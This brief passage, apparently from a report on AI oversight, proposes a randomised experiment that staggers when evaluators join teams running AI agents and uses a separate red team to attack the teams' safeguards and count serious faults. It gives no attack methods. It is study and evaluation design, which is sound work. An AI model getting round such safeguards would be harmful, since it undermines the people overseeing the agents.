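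Developers could produce better evidence than these comparisons by varying when evaluators arrive. A company with 12 teams that run AI agents could place evaluators with six of them, chosen at random, and with the other six three months later. Just before evaluators join the second six, a separate group would attack all 12 teams' safeguards and count the serious faults. With so few teams, the experiment would detect only a large difference, but several developers could run the same experiment and combine their results.
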